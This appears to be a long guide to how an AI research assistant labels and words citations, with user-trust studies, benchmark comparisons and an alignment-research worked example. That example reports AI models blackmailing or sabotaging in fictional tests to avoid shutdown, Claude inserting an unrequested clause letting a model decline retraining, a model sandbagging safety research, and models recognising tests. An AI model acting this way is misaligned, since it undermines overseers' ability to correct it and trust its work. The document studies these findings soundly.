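A simple way to test whether a verb endorses a claim is to add a denial. "They argue that the method is safe, but it isn't" makes sense. The same sentence contradicts itself with "show" and sounds odd with "found", so "found" is risky when the assistant has doubts. "Points out" and "notes" also fail the test, although they look neutral. "Claims" usually suggests that the writer is sceptical.

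An assistant should use "shows" only for results it endorses, and it should keep the source's own hedges. For example, the paper that said deposits "may represent early changes" suggested that β amyloid appears early, but didn't report or show it.

The verb alone can't express all five evidence labels, so the rest of the sentence has to help express them. The table rewrites one sentence for each relation, using the claim that β amyloid builds up in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. The examples follow the kinds of paper that Greenberg describes, with letters in place of names.

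| Relation | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Supports | Team A found β amyloid in patients' muscle fibres but did not say how many fibres had it. |
| Partial support | Team B found β amyloid in a few muscle fibres from two of five patients and none in the other three. |
| Contradicts | Team C looked for β amyloid in patients' muscle fibres and found none. |
| Mentions | The authors of Review D repeat that β amyloid builds up in patients' muscle fibres, citing Team A, and have no data of their own. |
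| Silent | Paper E does not discuss β amyloid in muscle. |

The assistant will rarely need the last sentence, since it should normally drop a source that doesn't address the claim. That sentence is useful when other authors have cited the source for the claim and the reader might expect to see it.

Readers can't tell from any of the five sentences whether the assistant believes the claim. That needs its own sentence, such as "I don't think these studies establish that β amyloid builds up in most patients, because the teams that reported numbers found very little of it." The "I" shows that the judgement is the assistant's. If the assistant wrote only "The evidence is weak," readers would have to guess whether that was its own opinion or a reviewer's.

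### Whether readers trust citations that prove nothing

Careful wording only helps people who notice it, and many readers seem to be reassured by the mere presence of a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

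Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a model that controlled for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random removed 0.27 of that. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. By these figures, random citations raised trust only about a third as much as non-random ones.

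That loss of 0.27 points is odd because participants rarely checked the citations. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the address only by moving the mouse over one, which they did for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. Answers whose random citations were checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, which is too small a drop, in too few answers, to explain most of the difference. Some of the difference may be chance. The researchers also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each participant gave ten of them, so the published error margins understate the uncertainty.

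Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence from a larger experiment. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, they showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI search on nine public issues, such as gun control and inflation. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. However, links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine issues.

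In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two AI search systems in real use. People preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its sentence. In the researchers' model of people's preferences, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so both were almost equally associated with preference. This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to people for other reasons.

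Experts may be harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers to scientific questions, found that voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. The two results are not fully independent, because Hou and colleagues mostly analysed SciArena's votes, though they saw the same pattern in a second collection of only 169 comparisons. By contrast, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes for literature reviews.

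Sources can also help readers catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on the correct answers and less likely to rely on the wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to rely on both. These participants probably had more reason to look at the sources than Li and Aral's did, because they were trying to get each question right rather than only rating what they read.

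*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers. An assistant should therefore assume that many readers will see that a citation is there and learn nothing else about it.

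### Visible labels or plain wording

An assistant could label every citation with a term such as "supports" or "mentions", or it could express the relation in the wording of the sentence. None of these experiments compared the two, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared ways of presenting supporting information.

The closest evidence comes from Li and Aral, who highlighted parts of some answers to show how confident the AI was, with green for high confidence and orange for low. Highlighting reduced trust even when it included green passages, and people spent less time on the highlighted answers. They may have taken any marking as a warning. Labels on citations could have the same effect, although a word such as "supports" is easier to interpret than a colour.

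Showing the evidence itself seems more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes citations that open a small window showing the steps and results of a data analysis. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation. The study was about data analysis, but an assistant could easily show the passage it stored for each citation in the same way.

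Labels let a reader scan a page for every "contradicts", and a developer can count and test them. But a label is easy to lose when somebody copies a sentence into another document, and a reader may take "supports" to mean that the assistant agrees with the claim. A wrong label may also give the claim more authority than a citation alone would. Plain wording avoids these problems and can include the limits of the evidence, such as "in a few fibres from two of five patients".

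By default, the assistant should probably say in the sentence how the source relates to the claim, keep the label in the citation's record, and show the stored passage when the reader points at the citation. Visible labels are most useful for sources that contradict the claim, only mention it, or haven't been checked. Unchecked sources need a label because readers will otherwise assume that every unmarked citation has passed a check.

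### Stating a verdict or only reporting

A cautious developer might want the assistant to describe the sources and leave the conclusion to the user. The user may know more about the subject, and a wrong verdict from a fluent assistant could mislead many people at once. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) were similarly reluctant to rely fully on AI's judgements, though they saw that it could save them effort.

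An assistant that only reports what sources say still makes judgements, because it decides which papers to include, in what order and at what length. If it had summarised the β amyloid literature in proportion to what authors wrote, it would have presented an almost unanimous field, and most readers would have taken that as a verdict. The same would have happened with the letter on opioid addiction.

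Withholding the answer may not make users think harder either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. Some saw a standing disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to that summary, making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that giving a verdict is also risky, because a persuasive explanation may win people over even when the verdict is wrong.

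On balance, an assistant should state a verdict when it has read the main sources, and keep it separate from its description of them. It should give its main reason and say what evidence would change its mind, so that the user has something specific to disagree with. In 2007, it might have written this about the β amyloid claim: "Four papers from one laboratory report β amyloid in patients' muscle fibres. Three other laboratories examined 35 patients and found affected fibres in only seven. I don't think the build-up is an established feature of the disease, because the four papers don't report how many fibres were affected. A larger study that counted affected fibres could change my view."

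If the assistant has read only abstracts, or if its conclusion depends on how closely the studies are related, it should say so and give no verdict. "I have read two of the nine studies and can't judge this yet" is more useful to a user than a hedged opinion whose basis is unclear.

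## A worked example from alignment research

Suppose a researcher is planning safety training for a new model and asks an assistant whether good behaviour learned in one setting holds in another. The assistant drafts the claim "Alignment training carries over to situations unlike the training cases" and looks for sources. It finds two from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they seem to disagree. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that improved Claude's behaviour in tests quite different from the training material. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

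### What Kutasov and colleagues tested

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to find training that would fix the underlying problem, not just improve the test score. They mostly gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main measure for Sonnet 4 was its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

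The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also contained open reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of that material. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

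Transcripts in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked better. With 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) instead of 85 million, misbehaviour in the three scenarios again fell to about 1%, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audit. In another experiment, the researchers used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

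Two statements in the post's introduction are stronger than the results support. The introduction gives the rate of misbehaviour after the advice training as zero, while the results imply about 1%. It also says that adding descriptions of software tools to the chat training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but the results section describes "a small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better. An assistant that read only the introduction would repeat both overstatements and could back them with exact quotations.

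### Records for three sources

Blog posts usually have no DOI, so the assistant has to confirm that a post exists by opening it and checking the title, authors and date. Even then, a program that took the first line as the title would report a mismatch for *Teaching Claude Why*, because that page opens with the name of the blog.

Suppose also that the page reader returned only the opening of Lindsey's post, and that the assistant got the phrase "often generalizes poorly" from someone else's summary. The third source in the table is the index of Anthropic's alignment blog, which describes the study by Kutasov and colleagues in one sentence. All three records are for the claim as first drafted.

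| Field | Kutasov and colleagues | Lindsey | Anthropic's blog index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source version | Web page dated 8 May 2026 | Web page dated 3 December 2026, opening only | Web page, copy saved when read |
| Passage | It is "possible to do principled alignment training that generalizes" | "often generalizes poorly", taken from a summary | The study asks "how well safety-training techniques generalize" |
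| Relation | Partial support | Unchecked | Silent |
| Scope | Mostly two Claude models; three fictional scenarios and an automated audit | Unknown until the passage is read | None |
| Later reception | No replication by another company found | Too recent | Not relevant |
| Own judgement | Some training carries over; unclear how much does | None yet | Don't cite for this claim |

The index mentions the study but not the claim, because it gives the study's question without the answer. A citation classifier would label the index a mention, and an assistant that confused the two meanings of "mention" might list it as a second source for the claim. A newsletter that repeated the 1% result without adding data would mention the claim itself.

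Lindsey's label depends on the text around the phrase. If Lindsey describes experiments or gives an argument, the post contradicts the claim as a general rule. If Lindsey states the conclusion only to explain the team's priorities, the label should be "mentions", because the five labels record evidence and a bare denial contains none. The assistant would then have to say in its sentence that Lindsey disagrees, since the label wouldn't show it. The evidence could also be in another document. Earlier in the post, Lindsey says that a recent Claude model is much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and refers readers to section 6.6.4.10 of a system card, the long report a company publishes about a new model.

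### How the wording changes the label

The drafted claim is unclear about whether alignment training always, usually or sometimes carries over. Each version gets a different label, even though the source is the same.

| Wording | Label for Kutasov and colleagues | Conflict with Lindsey's phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training always carries over to situations unlike the training cases. | Contradicts | Yes |
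| It usually carries over. | Partial support | Perhaps |
| Some of it carries over. | Supports | No |
| Training Claude Sonnet 4 to advise users on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios from 22% to about 1%. | Supports | No |
| The same training would have the same effect on Claude Fable 5.2. | Silent | No |

The first version fails because training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the audit results. The second gets only partial support because Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about techniques that had worked surprisingly well, so those successes can't show how often alignment training succeeds. The last version concerns a model that Anthropic released six months after the study.

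Even the fourth version could mislead someone who wanted to copy the method. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 19%. A researcher who relied on the fourth version and collected ordinary advice transcripts would probably be disappointed.

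"Unlike the training cases" is also a matter of degree. In both the advice transcripts and the tests, somebody can reach a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, but in the tests the AI itself faces the temptation and can act. A strict reader might call this the same situation in a new format. The constitution documents and the stories are further from the tests, and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on them had a smaller effect, but the 65% and 19% are for blackmail alone, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages over three scenarios.

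### Whether the two sources conflict

Lindsey remarks that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Often" allows for exceptions, and Kutasov and colleagues report several failures that fit the remark. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the researchers saw the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

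So the two sources probably agree that some methods carry over and others don't. They could still disagree about how often methods succeed, or about newer models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable, and Lindsey was writing seven months later.

The assistant should not treat the two posts as independent. Lindsey co-wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) with Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two posts may draw on the same unpublished results. Lindsey's remark is a little more credible because it is an employee's admission that the company's training often falls short, but this can't replace data.

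Two other studies bear on the claim, and both came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Earlier training may therefore affect whether later training carries over and what carries over, and researchers who studied only the examples would miss this. Three of the five authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

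Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. That supports the version with "some", although a second benchmark for deception is a less demanding test of transfer than moving from giving advice to acting. Anthropic adds in its summary that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, which were the least likely to undo those gains.

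### A careless answer and a corrected one

A careless assistant might turn these sources into the following paragraph.

> Research shows that alignment training carries over to new situations. Kutasov et al. eliminated blackmail by training Claude to give ethical advice, and Li et al. and Chen et al. later confirmed the result. However, Lindsey has shown that alignment training generalizes poorly, so experts remain divided.

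Every source in it exists and is on topic, so it would pass a link check. But by writing "shows", the assistant endorses the claim without any limit, and by writing "eliminated", it repeats the zero from the introduction and omits that the tests were fictional. Li, Wichers and colleagues can't have confirmed the result later, because they published three days earlier. Chen and colleagues were testing methods that their own agents had proposed. By writing "has shown", the assistant credits Lindsey with evidence it never saw, and by writing "experts remain divided", it invents a dispute between colleagues whose statements are compatible.

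The corrected version is longer, mostly because it says what the researchers tested.

> Some alignment training changes how a model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on carefully edited conversations in which an AI advised users about ethical dilemmas. In three fictional scenarios where the model had to act for itself, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on scenarios like the tests also lowered that rate but didn't improve the results of a broader audit. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". I haven't yet checked what evidence Lindsey gives. I think this kind of transfer is real in the models studied, but I can't say how common it is, because I found no test by another company. A replication on another company's models would make me more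 confident.

The researcher can act on this answer by trying edited advice transcripts and measuring the result on something other than scenarios like those used in training.

### What makes alignment sources hard to mark

Much of the evidence in this field is in places that citation indexes may not cover. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, OpenAI's system cards run to about 60 pages and now contain a large amount of its public safety work. Citing a whole card is almost useless to a reader, so the assistant should give the section and the model. Other findings are on forums. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) give two paragraphs to an improved tool for reading a model's internal states and leave the details and most of the experiments to a forum post.

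Forum usernames can cause errors both in checking citations and in judging whether sources are independent. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is by Evan Hubinger, but the forum's citation data give only his username, evhub. A program that compared surnames could therefore flag a correct reference to Hubinger as suspicious. An assistant could also count the essay as independent of *Teaching Claude Why*, although Hubinger is an author of both. The essay is a public version of an internal Anthropic document, and its acknowledgements thank Lindsey and five of the study's other authors.

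The essay also argues for concern without reporting a new experiment, so the assistant should write "argues" and not "finds". Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. An assistant could therefore cite the essay on either side of a debate about how well alignment is going, and should be careful about which half it quotes.

Authors sometimes say how much weight a text should carry, usually at the top, and a program that extracts snippets is likely to leave this out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey open their update by asking readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but a note above the text attributes its broader judgements to the Apollo authors alone. An assistant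 that wrote "researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic argue" would attribute those judgements to people the note excludes. The scope field is a good place for both kinds of note.

The findings also become harder to check as new models are released. Kutasov and colleagues could use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Later models may have read about those scenarios, so a low blackmail rate could mean only that the model recognises the test. Outsiders can't repeat the original work exactly either, because they don't have the unfinished versions of Claude that some of the experiments started from.

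When outsiders try something similar, their reports may be informal and hard to interpret. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare training documents meant to make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on. Claude had added a clause to the material, unasked, that allowed a model to decline changes it found abhorrent, so the documents had taught the opposite of what Lundqvist wanted. An assistant that overlooked the clause could easily record the result as evidence that training on documents doesn't carry over. Lundqvist calls the account "highly anecdotal", and the training did work for the other beliefs in the experiment. The right label for the claim about transfer is probably "mentions", with a note about the clause.

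### Assistants built for alignment researchers

Developers seem to have published little about how assistants made for alignment researchers show their sources. The closest example is the set of agents that Chen and colleagues built, which run on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes and tries to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the benchmarks measure how well the method works, not how accurately the agent describes the papers it read. An agent could misread a paper, get a good idea from the misreading and score well. The misreading is harmless if the benchmark score is the only output, but a good score doesn't show that a literature review written by the same agent would be accurate.

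An assistant could also use maps of the field that people have built by hand to find opposing views. On the *Shallow review* website, the page *Reverse engineering*, about efforts to work out how neural networks compute, lists critiques separately from research outputs. Both lists mix forum posts with papers. An entry's heading doesn't establish what the entry is evidence for. For example, the title of *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, listed under "Critiques", suggests that it examines the critics and may not side with them. The assistant would still have to open each entry and compare it with the claim.

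The AI research assistant also shouldn't be the only one to check its marks, because a model can do worse on safety research without disclosing it. Mowshowitz reported this of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *AI #194* (2026).

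## Measuring whether the marks are right

To find out how often an assistant's labels are right, a developer has to compare them with labels from people who have read the sources. Published citation benchmarks can't replace that comparison, because most give the same score to a source that contradicts a claim and one that never addresses it.

### Building the test set

Each test item pairs one claim with one source. Most pairs should be a random sample from reports the assistant has written for real users, since nothing else shows how often it errs in ordinary use. For an assistant used in alignment research, the sample will include forum posts and system cards as well as papers.

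People can only label a claim that makes sense on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison. The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The paper's annotators first decide whether they can understand a sentence in its context, and compare it with the source only if they can.

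A random sample will contain few contradicting sources. If they make up 2% of pairs, the developer has to label about 1,000 pairs to find 20. Adding extra pairs that the assistant itself labelled "contradicts" would make the assistant look better than it is, because those pairs leave out the contradictions it missed.

Matched sets are a better way to add rare cases. Take the claim that punishing a model for lying makes it more honest in new situations. The developer pairs it with an experiment that found this, an experiment that found the opposite, and a review that repeats the claim without data. An assistant that goes by how plausible the claim sounds will give all three pairs the same label and get only one right. The developer can also reverse the claim, which swaps the correct labels for the two experiments. The sources should be similar in length and style, or the assistant may recognise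 reviews by their lack of numbers. Results from matched sets belong in a separate table, because the developer chose how often each label appears.

Two experts then label each pair without seeing the assistant's label or each other's. They should work from the same text as the assistant. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 300 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made when checking citations, and attributed 26.8% of them to the human annotators having read whole web pages while the model had only extracts.

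The experts should also mark the sentences that justify each label, so that an assistant fails if it reaches the right label from the wrong passage. SciFact, a test of scientific fact-checking described in *Fact or Fiction* (2020), has a strict score that works this way. A system may pick out at most three sentences from an abstract, and its label counts only if those include a complete set of the sentences that annotators marked.

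Some disagreements between experts come from unclear instructions. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, ran three pilot rounds to clear up ambiguities before three annotators independently rated each citation. Agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Others will remain after the experts have talked. Hirsch and colleagues had a third annotator make the final call, which gives every item one answer but hides how contested it was. The developer should keep both original labels and mark the pair as disputed. If the experts can't settle 20 of 200 pairs, the assistant's accuracy could shift by up to 10 percentage points depending on whose labels are used, so the developer should report a range.

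Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per item and earned $35 an hour. At those rates, two labels for each of 200 pairs would take about 67 hours and cost about $2,300. Checking claims against full papers would probably take longer.

### What the benchmarks measure

Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), tests whether a typical reader would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. For example, a paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports a sentence stating his age when the album came out, although the reader has to work out the age. AIS doesn't assess the quality of the source or the truth of the sentence, so it measures how accurately a system reports its sources, not whether the system should endorse them.

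AIS needs human annotators. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar judgement in the ALCE benchmark. A system answers 3,000 questions and cites passages of about 100 words. An entailment model then outputs 1 if one text follows from another and 0 if it doesn't.

Citation recall in ALCE is the share of sentences that their cited passages, joined together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and are not irrelevant to it. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. Passage 2 is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence on its own but passages 4 and 5 together do. If the three passages together don't support the sentence, all three citations score zero for precision, even if one of the passages supports half of the sentence.

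SciFact contains 1,409 claims, each paired with one or more research paper abstracts. It uses the fact-checkers' three labels described earlier, and 516 of the claims have no abstract with evidence either way. *SciFact-Open* (2022) uses the same labels with a larger collection of abstracts, and the system has to find the evidence itself. This is closer to an assistant's job, because an assistant has to find a contradicting paper before it can label it.

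Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven existing datasets. One, from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), had separate labels for sources that contradict a claim and sources that don't settle it. Other datasets had only "yes" and "no". To make the datasets comparable, Li and colleagues reduced all the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", which removed the distinction between contradicting a claim and not settling it.

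In CiteEval, annotators rate the citations on each sentence from 1 to 5 after reading all the passages the system retrieved, including those it didn't cite. They can therefore mark down a citation when a better source was available. In one example, a system cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book would be more credible. Annotators can also recommend deleting a citation as "misleading", but they have no separate label for contradiction.

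| Benchmark | Possible verdicts | Separates contradiction from silence? |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Attributable or not | No |
| ALCE | 1 or 0 | No |
| SciFact | Supports, refutes, no info | Yes |
| AttributionBench | Attributable or not | No |
| CiteEval | Rating from 1 to 5 | No |

None of the five benchmarks has a label for a source that repeats a claim without evidence. Such a source passes under AIS and ALCE. "According to this review, addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" accurately reports many reviews that had no data beyond Porter and Jick's letter. An assistant could score perfectly on ALCE and still present all of those reviews as support. A developer who wants to measure whether an assistant distinguishes supporting a claim from mentioning it has to label new pairs, because a higher score on these benchmarks won't show whether it does.

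Partial support has received slightly more attention. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four categories, including one for partial support, and relabels 215 examples from ALCE by hand using the same categories. Those examples might usefully supplement a developer's own test.

### Where the scores stand

In 2023, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 74% and a precision of 73% on one of ALCE's three question sets. On another, drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about half of the output from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported F1 scores on ALCE of 60% for Llama 3.1 70B and 62% for Mixtral 8x22B. A much smaller model, trained only to add citations to the same answers, did about as well.

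In 2026, Hirsch and colleagues measured the recall of whole reports by three open deep research systems. AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. Some of MS-Agent's failures look easy to fix, since its reports sometimes cited its internal notes by number instead of citing the original documents.

These figures are useful mainly as a warning that the score depends heavily on the system built around a model. They don't form a trend, because the questions, systems and judges all differ, and none of the figures describes the strongest models of late 2026.

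AttributionBench tests models that judge citations rather than models that write them. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the benchmark's own examples reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80, but the average obscures a tendency to accept bad citations. On questions from subject experts, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claim-source pairs (32.8% of the whole set, half of which was unsupported) and rejected just 16% of the supported ones. With reasoning, it accepted 53% of the unsupported pairs and rejected 28% of the supported ones. Newer models presumably do better, but developers should check whether a judge still tends to accept bad citations, since that would hide the most harmful mistakes.

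*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* reports a more encouraging 85% accuracy for GPT-4. The test examples came from New Bing, which ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that this may have inflated the result.

Xu and colleagues also built an automatic version of CiteEval. Its scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with at most 0.42 for metrics that automate AIS. The comparison favours CiteEval because the human annotators followed its guidelines and its automatic version used GPT-4o, while the AIS metrics used an older, smaller model. Another existing metric that used GPT-4o reached 0.61, so a better model may account for a good part of the improvement.

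### A test with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer has 200 pairs that the experts agree on, and the assistant labels them as follows. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out partial support and silence to keep the table small.

| Experts' label | Assistant: supports | Assistant: contradicts | Assistant: mentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 90 | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Contradicts | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
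| Mentions | 30 | 2 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 126 | 13 | 61 | 200 |

The assistant labels 90 + 10 + 48 = 148 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 74%. But most of the labels a reader sees are "supports", and 36 of those 126 (29%) are wrong. Six of the 36 are on sources that contradict the claim. The other 30 are on sources that only mention it, a mistake that appears hundreds of times in the opioid literature.

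The assistant also misses half of the 20 contradictions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 30% to 70%, so the developer can't tell a fairly good detector from a poor one. With 100 contradicting pairs and the same miss rate, the interval would shrink to between 40% and 60%. The share of false support marks is based on 126 labels, and its interval is about 21% to 37%.

If the assistant's errors were independent, it would get all three labels right in 27% of matched sets (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60). The share of sets with all three labels right is a stricter test of whether it reads the sources.

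The 29% also depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose that in ordinary use, 800 of every 1,000 sources support their claims, 40 contradict them and 160 mention them. With the same error rates, the assistant would produce 720 correct "supports" labels and 72 false ones, so 9% of its "supports" labels would be false. The developer should publish the whole table and use the mix in the random sample to estimate how often users will see false labels.

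Partial support should be counted separately. A "supports" label on a source that only partly supports the claim overstates the evidence, but a reader who opens the source will still find something relevant. Counting the label as a false support mark would group a wording problem with citations that should be removed, while counting it as correct would hide the most common error in some of the tests described earlier.

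### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A researcher who sees "mentions" on a supporting source may waste ten minutes checking it, while one who sees "supports" on a failed replication may build a training method on a result that doesn't hold. The score should weight mistakes by these consequences, not by how similar the two labels seem.

Haan's weighted accuracy puts the labels in the order supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain, and deducts one point for each step between the right label and the given one. Labeling a well-supported citation "uncertain" therefore gets the maximum penalty of three points. Labeling an unsupported citation "supported" gets a penalty of only two, although it is much more likely to mislead somebody.

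The table below gives one possible set of costs based on harm. The values are judgements, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

| Experts' label | Assistant: supports | Assistant: contradicts | Assistant: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Contradicts | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With these penalties, the assistant in the example scores 182 points over the 200 pairs, where lower is better. A useless assistant that labelled every source "mentions" would score 160 and never produce a false support mark.

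This could mean that the first assistant's marks do more harm than good, or that the penalty for withholding support is too low. If marking a supporting source as "mentions" added 2 points instead of 1, the first assistant would score 191 and the useless one 260. The ranking depends on this one penalty, which nobody can measure precisely, so a developer should set the penalties before seeing the results and show how the ranking changes under other plausible values.

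The simplest protection is to report both the share of "supports" labels that are false and the share of supporting sources that get the label. For the assistant in the example, these are 29% and 90%. An assistant that always answers "mentions" has no false "supports" labels, but it also gives that label to 0% of the supporting sources.

An assistant can improve even this pair of figures without becoming more useful, by citing only sources that are easy to check or by weakening each claim until almost any source supports it. Gao and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which a system returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE's separate fluency measure detected the problem because the answer was much longer than a person would write. Returning only the first two sentences fixed the length but missed much of the correct answer.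 A test of citation labels likewise needs a separate measure of whether the report answers the question.

Xu and colleagues calculate their score in two ways, one that penalises sentences with missing citations and one that ignores them. The second fits what a reader sees in many commercial products, but it leaves another loophole, since a developer who optimised for it could raise the score by citing less.

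Choosing outputs by an automatic score can improve the citations as well as the score. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, ChatGPT's recall on one question set rose from 74% to 85%, and human annotators also found the citations better. The developer can check for gaming by keeping some human-labelled pairs out of all tuning.

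### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Experts can label a few hundred citations, but an assistant may produce thousands a day. Developers therefore use a judge model to flag bad citations and often report the share it flags as the error rate. That share is wrong unless the number of good citations the judge flags happens to equal the number of bad ones it misses.

Suppose the judge catches 85% of bad citations and clears 90% of good ones, and that it flags 30% of all citations. Some of the flags are false alarms, and some bad citations have no flag. If *r* is the true share of bad citations, then

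0.30 = 0.85*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*),

because the judge flags 85% of the bad citations and 10% of the good ones. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27.

Of 1,000 citations, about 267 would be bad. The judge would flag 300 in total, 227 of the bad ones and 73 good ones. The correction estimates how many citations are bad but can't identify which ones.

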